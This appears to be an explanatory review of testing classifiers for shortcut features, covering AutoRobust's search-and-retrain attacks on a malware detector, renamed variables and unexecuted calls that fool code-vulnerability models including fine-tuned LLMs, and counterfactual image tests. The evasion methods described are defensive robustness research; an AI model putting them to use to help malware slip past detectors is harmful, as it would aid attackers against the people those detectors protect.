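Preserved semantics is the most important of the four for finding shortcuts, because it determines whether a changed prediction is a mistake. The other three mainly determine whether the mistake could occur in practice. A malicious program is still malicious if its code looks obviously artificial, so a detector that misses it is wrong. The detector may not need fixing, though, if it fails only on programs nobody could produce.

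### From a changed prediction to a repair

The full procedure has five steps.

1. People who know the domain write the list of allowed transformations, without reference to any particular classifier.
2. A search takes samples that the classifier gets right and looks for variants that change the prediction.
3. The investigators record how each successful variant differs from its original.
4. They retrain the classifier on the original samples together with the variants, giving each variant its original's label.
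5. A new search, started from scratch, looks for further failures in the retrained classifier.

Changing a sample in one way can introduce other differences, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, adding a function call to a program may require valid inputs and other code that the call depends on. Investigators therefore need to compare everything the classifier reads before and after the change, not just what they meant to change.

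A toy malware detector illustrates the steps. It adds up the weights of four features and flags a program if the total is 3 or more. A certain pattern in the file name adds 2. A start-up entry, which makes a program run whenever the computer starts, adds 1.5. A call to a certain operating system function (an API call) adds 1. A known vendor's key in the registry, the Windows database of settings, subtracts 2. One malicious program has only the first three features, so it scores 4.5 and the detector flags it.

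Suppose the list allows only renaming files and adding entries. Renaming the file removes the pattern and lowers the score to 2.5. Adding the vendor's key also lowers it to 2.5. Either change alone makes the detector call the program benign, although the program behaves exactly as before. The search therefore exposes two brittle features, the file-name pattern and the vendor's key, without anyone judging them individually.

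The search doesn't test the start-up entry or the API call, because the list includes no change that removes them. Either could be essential to the harm or another coincidence in the training data.

A search that stops at its first success may find only the renaming. Retraining on renamed copies, labelled malicious, gives the detector a reason to stop using file names and put more weight on the features that remain. Suppose the file-name weight falls to 0, the start-up entry rises to 2, the API call rises to 1.5 and the vendor's key stays at −2. A second round, with copies that contain the vendor's key, might then reduce that weight to 0 as well. The program's scores would be:

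| Version of the program | Original detector | After retraining on renamed copies | After also retraining on copies with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| File renamed | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Vendor's key added | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The middle column shows why the last step needs a new search. A search that had learned only to rename files would find no more failures after the first round, even though adding the key would still work. Similarly, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that their earlier searchers often failed against the retrained detector. They therefore trained new searchers in every round and did the final check on programs that neither the detector nor the searcher had seen. After 15 rounds, the attack success rate was close to zero.

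A detector can pass the test on one sample and still use a shortcut feature, so ruling out a shortcut takes many samples, although one can be enough to expose it. Suppose retraining had left the file-name pattern at 2 and the vendor's key at −2, but had raised the start-up entry to 3 and the API call to 2.5. The program would then score at least 3.5 in all four versions and would pass. But another malicious program, with only the file-name pattern and the API call, would score 4.5 before renaming and 2.5 after.

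Retraining can also reveal that the detector lacks the information it needs. A legitimate updater might have a start-up entry, the same API call and its vendor's key. After both changes, the malicious program would have exactly the same features as the updater. The detector would have to give both programs the same score whatever its weights, so it would either flag the updater or miss the malware. More retraining can't fix this, so the detector needs additional features of the programs.

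The choice of training samples also affects the repair. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted ImageNet images, accuracy under the exhaustive search rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised it to 52.76%. Adversarial training on tiny pixel changes, which were not on this list, reduced accuracy on the digits from 26.02% to 1.20% under the same search, although it raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10. These results support the view of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues that retraining should cover all changes possible in practice, and only those.

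Altered samples can introduce new shortcuts as well. Feder and colleagues warn that people who rewrite sentences to avoid one misleading cue, such as negation, may add another. In the toy detector, random letters would become a sign of malice if only malicious programs were renamed and every new name was a string of random letters. A new search could expose this, but only if the list also allowed names made of ordinary words.

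### Where the expert's knowledge goes

The procedure still depends on expert knowledge, but the expert judges kinds of change instead of features. Whoever writes the transformation set has to know what can vary in a sample without altering its class, but doesn't need to look inside the model.

Listing the changes that leave a sample's class intact can greatly reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues considered three kinds of change (adding, replacing and removing) for each of 13 categories of entry in their reports. That makes 39 decisions, however many entries a report contains, and the same decisions apply to any detector that reads those reports. Salient ImageNet required 5,000 judgments for a single network, and a different network would have different features to judge.

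Listing what may change doesn't make every decision easier. In the hospital example, an analyst still has to believe that writing style has no bearing on the diagnosis. Feder and colleagues also consider rewriting an American text for British readers. Changing "colors" to "colours" is straightforward, but whether "Congress" should become "Parliament" depends on whether the subject of the text should change along with its spelling. Someone has to decide this before the test begins, and careful people could disagree.

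A mistake in the list can also do more damage than misjudging one feature, because the search may apply the faulty transformation to every sample. Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their relations on three language models, in about 560,000 tests, and the models violated them 18% of the time on average. They examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real model errors. They attribute most of the false alarms to the method's limits on natural language, where a rewrite meant to preserve the meaning sometimes changes it.

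Text is probably harder than software, where running both versions of a program can catch many changes that break it. In either domain, an error in the list does more harm when the classifier is retrained on the variants. If an allowed transformation changes a sample's class, the variant goes into the training set with the wrong label, and the classifier learns to ignore a difference that matters.

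## Malware detection: the method carried out in full

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues carried out the full procedure on a commercial malware detector, supplied by an industrial partner, that is one component of a widely known antivirus program. They call their system for testing and retraining it AutoRobust. Before retraining, a search through the allowed transformations usually found changes to a malicious program's report that made the detector misclassify the program. Often as few as ten changes were enough, although an average report has about 1,000 entries.

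### The detector and the programs

The detector uses hierarchical multiple-instance learning, which takes a raw structured report of any length as input. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The model turns each entry, such as a file name, into a list of numbers. It then merges the lists for all the entries in a category into a single list, whatever their number or order, and merges the categories in the same way into one list for the whole report (32 numbers in AutoRobust). The last layers compute a prediction from this list. Training adjusts all these steps together.

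With this design, nobody has to decide in advance which parts of a report are relevant. Pevný and colleagues count that as an advantage because it saves labour and avoids human bias. But nobody removes the irrelevant parts either, so a file name can become a feature as easily as a harmful command can. Pevný and colleagues note that a poorly trained model meant to identify devices on a network might tell them apart by the time of the scan.

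The team collected 26,200 Windows programs. The 8,600 harmless ones came from Chocolatey, a community-maintained collection of software packages, and spanned 2012 to 2020. The 17,600 malicious ones came from VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and spanned 2017 to 2020. The two classes came from different sources, as in Arp and colleagues' experiment, where the classifier partly learned which app store an app came from.

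For safety, the team ran the programs without a network connection. They therefore chose three malware families (groups of closely related malicious programs) known to show their malicious behaviour offline: virlock, vobfus and shipup. Some malware does not show this behaviour when it detects a test environment, so the team hid signs of the virtual machine and filled its disk with ordinary documents. They trained a two-class detector to separate malicious programs from harmless ones, and a multi-class detector to also name the family.

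Three families are a narrow sample. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, trained detectors of a different kind on 120 families and tested them on 550 others. A detector that has to recognise only three families can rely more successfully on the particular names those families leave behind. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that some programs may have shown only part of their behaviour without a network connection. The summaries given to the detector have no category for network activity.

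### Thirty-nine decisions

Each summary has 13 categories, which the table below groups by type. Resolved APIs are the external functions the program looked up, and mutexes are locks that stop two processes from using the same resource at once.

For each category, the team decided whether someone could add, replace or remove entries while the program kept its original function.

| Category | Add | Replace | Remove |
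|---|---|---|---|
| Files: all, read, written, deleted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registry keys: all, read, written, deleted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executed commands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolved APIs | Yes | No | No |
| Mutexes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Services: created, started | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason | A program can do extra things without losing its malicious function | Names can usually change freely, but replacing an API call could break the program | Removing behaviour would require rewriting the source code |

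Of the 39 yes-or-no decisions, 25 are permissions.

The team banned removal because it considered only attackers who have the finished program but not its source code. Someone with the source code might well rewrite the program to leave fewer traces while keeping it just as malicious. The ban only partly limits the search for shortcuts, because replacing an entry also removes the original. However, the search can't remove an API call, so it can't expose a detector that wrongly treats one as proof of malice.

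Allowing any registry key to be replaced is easier to dispute. Some keys, such as those that make a program run when the computer starts, work only where Windows looks for them. A report with one of these keys replaced would describe a program that no longer starts by itself and so has not kept its original function.

### Keeping an altered report consistent

The permitted changes came with conditions because the report's categories overlap. Suppose a malicious program writes a file, runs a Windows command that changes the firewall rules for that file, and then runs the file. The file's name appears in the lists of all files and written files, and in two executed commands. When the search renames the file in one place, AutoRobust replaces the old name throughout the report.

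The conditions also differ between categories. A mutex can have any name, but a file needs a valid path. Executed commands can be replaced less freely than the table suggests. A different command might not do the same job, and an invented one could crash the program, so the only parts of a command that can change are names that have also changed elsewhere.

The team made all these changes by editing the reports instead of altering and rerunning the programs. They estimate that a full training session with reruns, at 150 seconds each, would have taken about seven years on their equipment. Editing the reports took about 45 hours. They checked a handful of real runs by hand and found that the corresponding changes left the malware working. For all the other variants, the claim that the class stayed the same depends on the rules being right. The reports are also only a summary, so these edits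 can't be used to study behaviour that the summary leaves out.

### How the search chooses its changes

Even with these rules, there are too many possible variants to try them all. AutoRobust searches them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to choose the actions with higher rewards more often. At each step, the program takes the detector's 32-number summary of the current report as input and makes three choices.

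It chooses whether to add an entry, replace an existing one, or replace the entry that an explanation tool marks as most important. It also chooses which of the 13 categories to change, and whether to write a replacement as random characters, an English word, a word common in the class it is trying to imitate, or a mixture. Added entries always come from that class, and the more common ones are more likely to be picked. The three choices allow 156 combinations, but the system blocks any that would break the rules.

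The reward grows as the detector's score for the correct class falls and its score for the wrong class rises. Some versions also penalized the searcher for every extra step and for attempting a forbidden change. An attempt succeeds when the score for the correct class falls to 0.5 or below. It fails if the searcher first uses up its budget, which was 1,000 changes in one set of experiments and 2,000 in the other. Even 1,000 changes would be enough to replace nearly every entry in an average report.

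The explanation tool, from Pevný and colleagues, looks for the smallest part of a report that the model still assigns to the same class as the whole. Their example is a record of a device on a home network, with its addresses, open ports and advertised services. A single line naming the manufacturer, Sonos, could be enough for a model to classify the device as audio equipment, and that line would be the explanation.

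The tool first ranks the parts of the report by importance. One of the ranking methods that Pevný and colleagues compare, the Banzhaf value, comes from the theory of cooperative games. It keeps or drops each part at random, many times over, and records the model's confidence *f* in the original class. The value of part *c* is

$$B(c)\ =\ \mathbb{E}\big[f(S)\,\big|\,c\in S\big]\ -\ \mathbb{E}\big[f(S)\,\big|\,c\notin S\big],$$

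where *S* is the random selection of parts. In other words, it is the average confidence with the part present minus the average confidence without it. The tool then searches for a small set of parts that is enough for the original classification. The simplest search adds parts one at a time, always choosing the one that raises confidence most, until the confidence reaches a set threshold.

These explanations show the searcher which entries are enough for the current prediction, but a report may contain several such sets, and if the searcher alters one, another may still produce the same prediction. Pevný and colleagues state that the tool also can't identify entries whose *addition* would change the prediction. The searcher has to find useful additions by trial and error. In the toy detector described earlier, the tool could identify the file-name pattern but not the missing vendor's key.

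### Fifteen rounds of retraining

In each of the 15 rounds, the team collected the reports that the new searchers had altered, including both those that had fooled the detector and those on which the searcher had run out of budget. The team then trained the detector for one pass on a mixture of original and altered reports, all with their correct labels.

The team compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which follows the gradient of the loss and often finds changes that no real program could produce. The table gives the attack success rate of newly trained searchers on held-out test reports, and the accuracy on unaltered reports.

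| Detector | Retraining | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Two-class | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Two-class | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Multi-class | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multi-class | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multi-class | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

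Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the attack success rate after 15 rounds is always 0, but their own figures at the larger budget are 1.6% and 0.5%, down from 80.2% and 99.8%. The drop is very large, but the retrained detectors still failed on a few reports because of changes on the list.

The original multi-class detector failed more often than the two-class one, possibly because the searcher didn't have to make a program look harmless. Making the program's family less clear may have been enough to bring the score for the correct class down to 0.5.

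Gradient-based training barely helped. It trained the detector on damaging changes, but they were mostly the wrong ones. This supports the team's argument that retraining should use changes that are possible in practice. Neither method reduced accuracy on unaltered reports. The two-class detector's small rise in accuracy has little to do with the list, because gradient-based training produced the same rise. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the additional training itself may explain it.

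High accuracy on unaltered reports shows that the detector doesn't simply flag everything, but it may still be using shortcuts. Random strings and oddly placed English words appeared in the new training data mainly under malicious labels, so the detector could have learned to treat them as signs of malware, like the random file names in the toy example. The final searchers wrote replacements in the same four ways, so their failure doesn't rule this out. At the smaller budget, the two-class detector's average score for the correct class at the end of an attack was 1.00, up from 0.31 before retraining. That could be because the detector stopped relying on anything the searcher could change, or because it learned to recognise the changes.

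Testing the detector on harmless programs with renamed files would help tell the two apart. If the detector had learned to recognise edited names, it would start flagging those programs.

### From file names to API calls

The explanations provide separate evidence about what changed inside the detector. The team collected them in every round and calculated each category's share of the entries.

At first, files made up a disproportionate share of the two-class detector's explanations. That share fell over the rounds, while registry keys and resolved APIs became more prominent and stayed so. The share of executed commands rose steadily, which surprised the team. Mutexes and services rarely appeared, as one would expect of categories with few entries. The multi-class detector followed a similar pattern, except that resolved APIs became its most important category.

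Files became less important, as the method should make them if the original detector had relied on arbitrary names. Resolved APIs became more important, which also fits, because entries in that category can't be replaced. The conditions on executed commands may explain why they became more important too, since the detector could still rely on the parts of a command that had to stay the same. Registry keys are harder to explain this way, because the retrained detector relied on them more even though the list allows the searcher to replace them.

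This evidence concerns categories of features, and a single category can contain both good evidence of malware and coincidences. A particular file name is probably a shortcut, but deleting hundreds of files may be a sign of malice. An API call may be essential to the harm or just a habit of one malware family's programmers. The shift to resolved APIs therefore shows that the detector moved towards features that the listed changes couldn't remove, though some of those features may not define malware.

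### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that their approach can guarantee a level of robustness, and they base this on the theorem mentioned earlier. In symbols, let *S*(π) be the share of correctly classified samples on which a search strategy π succeeds within its budget, and let π\* be the best possible strategy. Then a detector is robust with probability *p* exactly when

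$$p\ =\ 1-S(\pi^{*}).$$

If the searcher gets a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, its average reward equals its success rate. The strategy with the highest possible average reward therefore also has the highest possible success rate. That strategy fails against the detector on all the remaining samples. This proof works for any detector and any list of function-preserving changes, because it doesn't depend on any facts about either.

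A trained searcher, written π̂, does at most as well as π\*, so

$$S(\hat\pi)\le S(\pi^{*})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\ \le\ 1-S(\hat\pi).$$

A failed search therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. For the two-class detector with 2,000 changes, the measured rate of 1.6% means *p* is at most 98.4% on the tested reports. With 1,000 changes, the measured rate of 0% means *p* is at most 100%, which is true of every detector.

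The trained searchers may not have been the best possible. A searcher allowed 2,000 changes can do anything it could do with 1,000, so the best possible success rate can't fall as the budget grows. Yet the measured rate against the original multi-class detector fell from 100% to 99.8%. A drop that small could come from the choice of test reports or from an imperfect search.

The searcher's options were also coarser than a real attacker's. It could request an English word or a random string but couldn't choose the exact word or string, so even its best strategy might miss a particular name that would fool the detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues considered a searcher that edits individual characters, but judged that training it on reports averaging 70,000 characters would take too much computation.

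Training for longer might not solve the problem. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found that only 19 properly showed that training had settled on a stable strategy. They add that a stable strategy may still not be the best one.

A real guarantee is possible when the detector's structure rules out failure. Gimenez and colleagues obtain one for detectors that examine a program's file without running it. They choose features that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections in the file, and use a classifier whose malice score never falls when a feature rises. Let φ(*P*) be the features of program *P*, let *f* be the score, and let *P*′ be any program that an attacker can make from *P*. Then

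$$\varphi(P)\le\varphi(P')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f\big(\varphi(P)\big)\le f\big(\varphi(P')\big).$$

If the detector flags *P*, it must also flag *P*′, however many changes the attacker makes. Classifiers and features with this one-way property are called monotonic. The proof involves no search, so a better search method could not overturn it.

Gimenez and colleagues also measured how much detection quality they lost in exchange for the guarantee. They compared their 40 hand-picked features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand, and ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. The table gives detection quality as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

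| Detector | Features | Detection quality | Programs still caught after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 40 hand-picked | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 40 hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 hand-picked | 76.2% | 100% |

Both detectors in the last two rows withstood every attack tested, but only the monotonic one is proven to withstand any other attack possible under the same assumptions. That guarantee lowered detection quality by 13.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary network. The monotonic classifier was also not enough on its own, since it did no better than the ordinary trees with EMBER, where attackers can lower many of the features.

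The same reasoning would apply to AutoRobust's list, which for resolved APIs allows only additions. A detector that read only the resolved APIs, and whose score could only rise with each new entry, would be provably robust to every change on the list. But it would probably miss much of the malware that the full detector catches. The proof would also still depend on the list, and Gimenez and colleagues note that choosing their features took a risk analysis and good knowledge of what attackers can do, so their approach would need an expert in any new field.

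### How much the search adds to the list

A trained searcher may fool a detector because of its training or because of the changes it had available. The original study did not separate these two explanations. McFadden and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, rebuilt AutoRobust to do so.

They used the public dataset, *AutoRobust* (2024), which contains the reports without the programs. In place of the commercial detector they used DistilBERT, a small language model, which they had trained to classify the reports. Their searcher could add or replace entries in the same 13 categories but had no explanation tool, and it stopped after at most 1,000 steps. Its basic reward at each step was the drop in the detector's malice score *p*:

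$$r_t\ =\ p_{t-1}-p_t .$$

These rewards add up to the total drop in the score, so every step that lowers the score earns a reward. A second version added a success bonus that was larger when the searcher succeeded sooner.

McFadden and colleagues compared trained searchers with access to the detector's internal representation of a report, trained searchers without it, and a policy that picked every action at random. They ran each kind 20 times, with 20 test reports per run. The trained searchers could do better than random choice, but random choice already did well, and access to the detector's internals did not guarantee an improvement. McFadden and colleagues conclude that the available actions alone account for a large part of the performance.

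Random choice here is a much stronger search than one random change. The policy could make up to 1,000 cumulative changes to the same report, and it succeeded if the report fell below the threshold even once. It also benefited from knowledge that people had built into the actions. For instance, added entries always came from harmless programs, so even a random addition tended to make a report look more harmless.

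Much of the method's success comes from the list of changes and how they are carried out, so a simple random search may be enough to show that a detector relies on brittle features. Such a search needs no reinforcement learning, explanation tool or access to the detector's internals. Because the changes matter so much, a high attack success rate is weak evidence that the searcher is skilful. Papers in the field often don't clearly separate the two contributions. Of the 66 that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not clearly show that the trained policy improved on what its environment already made possible, and another 18 showed it only in part.

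The trained search may still be needed for repair, even when random changes work well as an attack. McFadden and colleagues attacked only one detector, not the commercial one, and did not repeat the 15 rounds of retraining. A detector that fails under random changes has many easily found weaknesses. Retraining should remove those first, and the rest may take a better search to find. When Engstrom and colleagues retrained image classifiers, training on random rotations and shifts helped far less than training on the worst of ten random ones.

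The original study compared AutoRobust with gradient-based training, which differed in both its search and its changes, so the comparison can't show how much the trained searcher contributed to AutoRobust's success. Measuring that would require retraining the commercial detector for 15 rounds on randomly chosen changes from the same list, then attacking it with the strongest searcher available. If it resisted the attack about as well as the AutoRobust version, the 39 decisions and the rules for carrying them out would explain most of AutoRobust's success.

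## Source code, images and text: what the same test has found

Source code suits this kind of test because some edits, such as renaming local variables or adding code that never runs, provably don't affect what the program does. For malware reports, by contrast, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had to rely on editing rules that they checked against only a handful of real runs.

Researchers have run such tests on vulnerability detectors, which predict whether source code, often a single function, contains a security flaw. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 227 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* and found that most treat the task as classification, so the label doesn't identify the line that causes the flaw.

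### Names and calls from the opposite class

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) describes a function with a memory leak. CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code, gave the function a 95% probability of being vulnerable. Renaming three variables lowered the probability to 23%, although the leak was still there.

The CausalVul method counts a feature as spurious if changing it keeps the code's behaviour the same but changes the model's prediction, and if the replacement comes from the training data. The last condition rules out the possibility that the model failed only because it had never seen the new name.

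Rahman and colleagues suspected that detectors use the names of variables and API calls. They counted how often each name appeared in vulnerable and in harmless training functions. For the variable test, they renamed variables in each vulnerable function, using names that are common in harmless code and never occur in vulnerable code, and did the reverse for harmless functions. For the API test, they inserted five blocks of five calls typical of the opposite class into each function, behind a condition that is never true. They also ran a random version of each test.

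They tested three models on two collections. Devign has 27,318 functions from two large C projects, and about half are vulnerable. Big-Vul has 188,636 functions, of which under 6% are vulnerable. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall *R* (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

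| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Names from the opposite class's top five | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Random code that never runs | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
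| Opposite-class API calls that never run | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Opposite-class names and calls together | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

For comparison, a detector that flagged every function in Big-Vul would score about 0.11, so the unexecuted calls made all three models roughly as useful as that detector. On Devign, flagging every function would score about 0.67, higher than any of the models scored even on unaltered code.

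Random names made no difference on Devign and little on Big-Vul, because the detectors had learned associations with particular names and random choice seldom picks one of them. Someone who ran only the random tests would have wrongly concluded that the detectors ignore names and unexecuted code. Choosing names by how often they appear with each class finds the learned associations much more reliably.

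By contrast, the random choices in McFadden and colleagues' attack worked well, partly because the added entries always came from the opposite class. Rahman and colleagues did not search for the most damaging name for each function, so such a search could lower the scores further.

The API result is easy to overstate. The memory leak in the paper's example comes from misusing an API call, so such calls are relevant evidence. The detector's error is counting calls that never run.

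### Averaging the names away

To repair the detectors, Rahman and colleagues used causal inference instead of retraining on altered functions, which they expected to take too long for large models. They assume that a hidden factor, such as who wrote the code, affects both the names and the flaws. For example, if junior developers like the name "myvar" and also make more mistakes, "myvar" will predict vulnerability without causing it. If *m* stands for the names and calls in a piece of code, the prediction they want for code *x* is

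$$P\big(Y\mid do(X=x)\big)=\sum_{m}P(Y\mid x,m)\,P(m).$$

Here *Y* is the label, and *do* means that someone sets the code to *x*, so its author's habits no longer affect it. Each set of names is weighted by how common it is overall, not by how often it appears with code like *x*.

They train a small network on two inputs. The first is the detector's usual representation of a function. The second represents a different function with the same label and, in the simplest version, as many of the same suspect names as possible. This second input comes from the early layers of the model, which tend to capture surface features. They hope the network learns to read the names from it. To classify a new function, they pair it with each of 40 random training functions and average the predictions, so the names in the second input stop favouring either class.

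But the function's own representation still contains its names, and the formula doesn't stop the network from using them there. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this representation has captured the real causes of flaws.

The repair helped modestly. On unaltered code, the best version for each model raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.05 on Devign and by 0.02 to 0.03 on Big-Vul. On Devign code with unexecuted calls added, the repair raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.57 for UniXcoder and from 0.52 to 0.62 for CodeBERT. On Big-Vul with the same change, no model scored above 0.14. The reported improvement of "up to 100%" on altered Big-Vul code is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

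Detectors trained on one collection also did better on the other, which matters because a shortcut in one set of projects may not exist in the next. UniXcoder, trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign, improved from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor. Rahman and colleagues compared their method only with the unrepaired models, so the results don't show whether retraining on functions with opposite-class names would have worked better.

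### Large language models and patched code

CodeBERT and its relatives are small by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five larger language models to detect vulnerabilities: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. They trained each model once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. Another language model, given the right answers, wrote the reasoning examples used in the second kind of training.

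They then made seven altered copies of each test function, each with one change: random parameter names, a random function name, unreachable code, extra comments, extra spaces, an unused function or extra line breaks. The verdict-only models' F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points. The reasoning models' scores mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points, and some rose slightly.

None of the seven changes targeted what a model had learned. Random tests on the older detectors also reduced performance only slightly, so the small falls here are weak evidence that the models ignore names.

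The classifiers did far worse on a different test in the same study. Huang and colleagues collected about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions and built two datasets from them. One added versions of those functions in which a developer had patched the flaw. The other added the same number of unrelated harmless functions. A patch often changes very little text but reverses the correct label, so in this test the prediction should change.

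Verdict-only models trained on the unrelated functions reached F1 scores of 78% to 84% on other data of that kind. On patched code, they flagged 94% to 95% of the fixed functions as vulnerable. Their F1 scores there were still about 72% to 73%, but flagging every function would have scored about the same. The models seem to have learned what code near a vulnerability looks like rather than what makes it vulnerable. A test that only checks whether predictions stay the same can't detect this, because a model that doesn't respond to the patch doesn't respond to harmless changes either.

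Models that wrote out their reasoning raised false alarms on 40% to 65% of patched functions, fewer than the other models, but they also missed many real vulnerabilities. They were right only 52% to 55% of the time on the patched dataset. Their stability under the seven changes therefore means little there, because a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. On the unrelated functions, where they were right 62% to 68% of the time, their stability is better evidence that reasoning helps.

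### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Researchers can also ask a language model what the flaw is, which allows a stricter test. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong line. It described the faulty line as good practice, so a developer who followed its report would have left the bug in place. Across ten other models and two kinds of prompt, 30.3% of correct verdicts on real vulnerabilities came with a wrong explanation.

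Lu and colleagues then tested whether the explanations survived changes to the code. They took 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection with known flaws, and removed comments and names that revealed the answer. They drew on 26 kinds of transformation, including renaming and adding code that never runs, and left the lines that caused the flaw unchanged. Every altered program had to compile, and two people checked that it still did the same thing. Five programs failed and were revised.

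Their measure, reasoning F1, counts a detected vulnerability only if the model's explanation also gives the right cause. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause, and its judgements on real vulnerabilities had matched those of human experts about 95% of the time. One prompt contained only the code, and the other, the guided prompt, also included the type of flaw to look for.

| Model | Code only, original | Code only, altered | Guided, original | Guided, altered |
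|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.4% | 14.4% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 41.3% | 19.3% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 28.3% | 9.4% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 11.9% | 67.3% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
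| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |

Lu and colleagues report that the average with the code-only prompt halved, falling 26.7 percentage points from 53.5% to 26.8%. The average with the guided prompt fell 14.5 points, from 62.0% to 47.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve, and only with the guided prompt. It found many more of the flaws in the altered programs, but its precision fell from 51.0% to 45.6%. Lu and colleagues found that it explicitly recognised the inserted changes, and they suspect its training included similar ones.

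Lu and colleagues' changes hurt the models' performance much more than the seven that Huang and colleagues tried, even though neither team tailored its changes to a model. The two studies differ in their models, programs and scoring, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that Lu and colleagues used a tool designed to make the altered code look as different as possible. Another is that they counted a wrong explanation as a failure even when the verdict was right.

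The Juliet programs are simple and artificial, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully carry over to real software. The ten models are no longer the strongest available, but the rewritten code in Zhu and colleagues' study affected current AI agents too.

### Images need a generator

Renaming a variable in source code takes only a search-and-replace command, but there is no equivalent for raising the eyebrows in a photograph without changing anything else. Rotations and shifts are easy to apply, but they can't test whether a classifier relies on eyebrows, clothing or lighting. To test that, researchers need a second model that can produce a realistic altered image.

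Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, used an autoencoder, as Müller and colleagues did. They adjusted the numbers that encode an image, moving them in the direction that lowered one classifier's output, usually until it had fallen by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave the altered image to other classifiers to see which of their outputs moved as well. If *x* is the rebuilt original, *x*′ the altered image, *f*<sub>b</sub> the classifier that guided the change and *f*₁ another classifier, the measure is

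$$\text{relative change}=\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the two outputs changed together, and a value near 0 means that the second classifier's output hardly changed. To check the method, Cohen and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to the output of a smile classifier. In their example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows in the generated picture visibly changed.

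The method also distinguishes correlations in the data from those a model uses. In a collection of celebrity faces, the labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but the relative change between their classifiers was low. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but the relative change was high.

On bird photographs, where the training data linked waterbirds to watery backgrounds, the average relative change with a water classifier was 0.35. A training method designed to reduce such dependence lowered this change to 0.25 and raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.69 to 0.92 on images chosen to break the link with the background.

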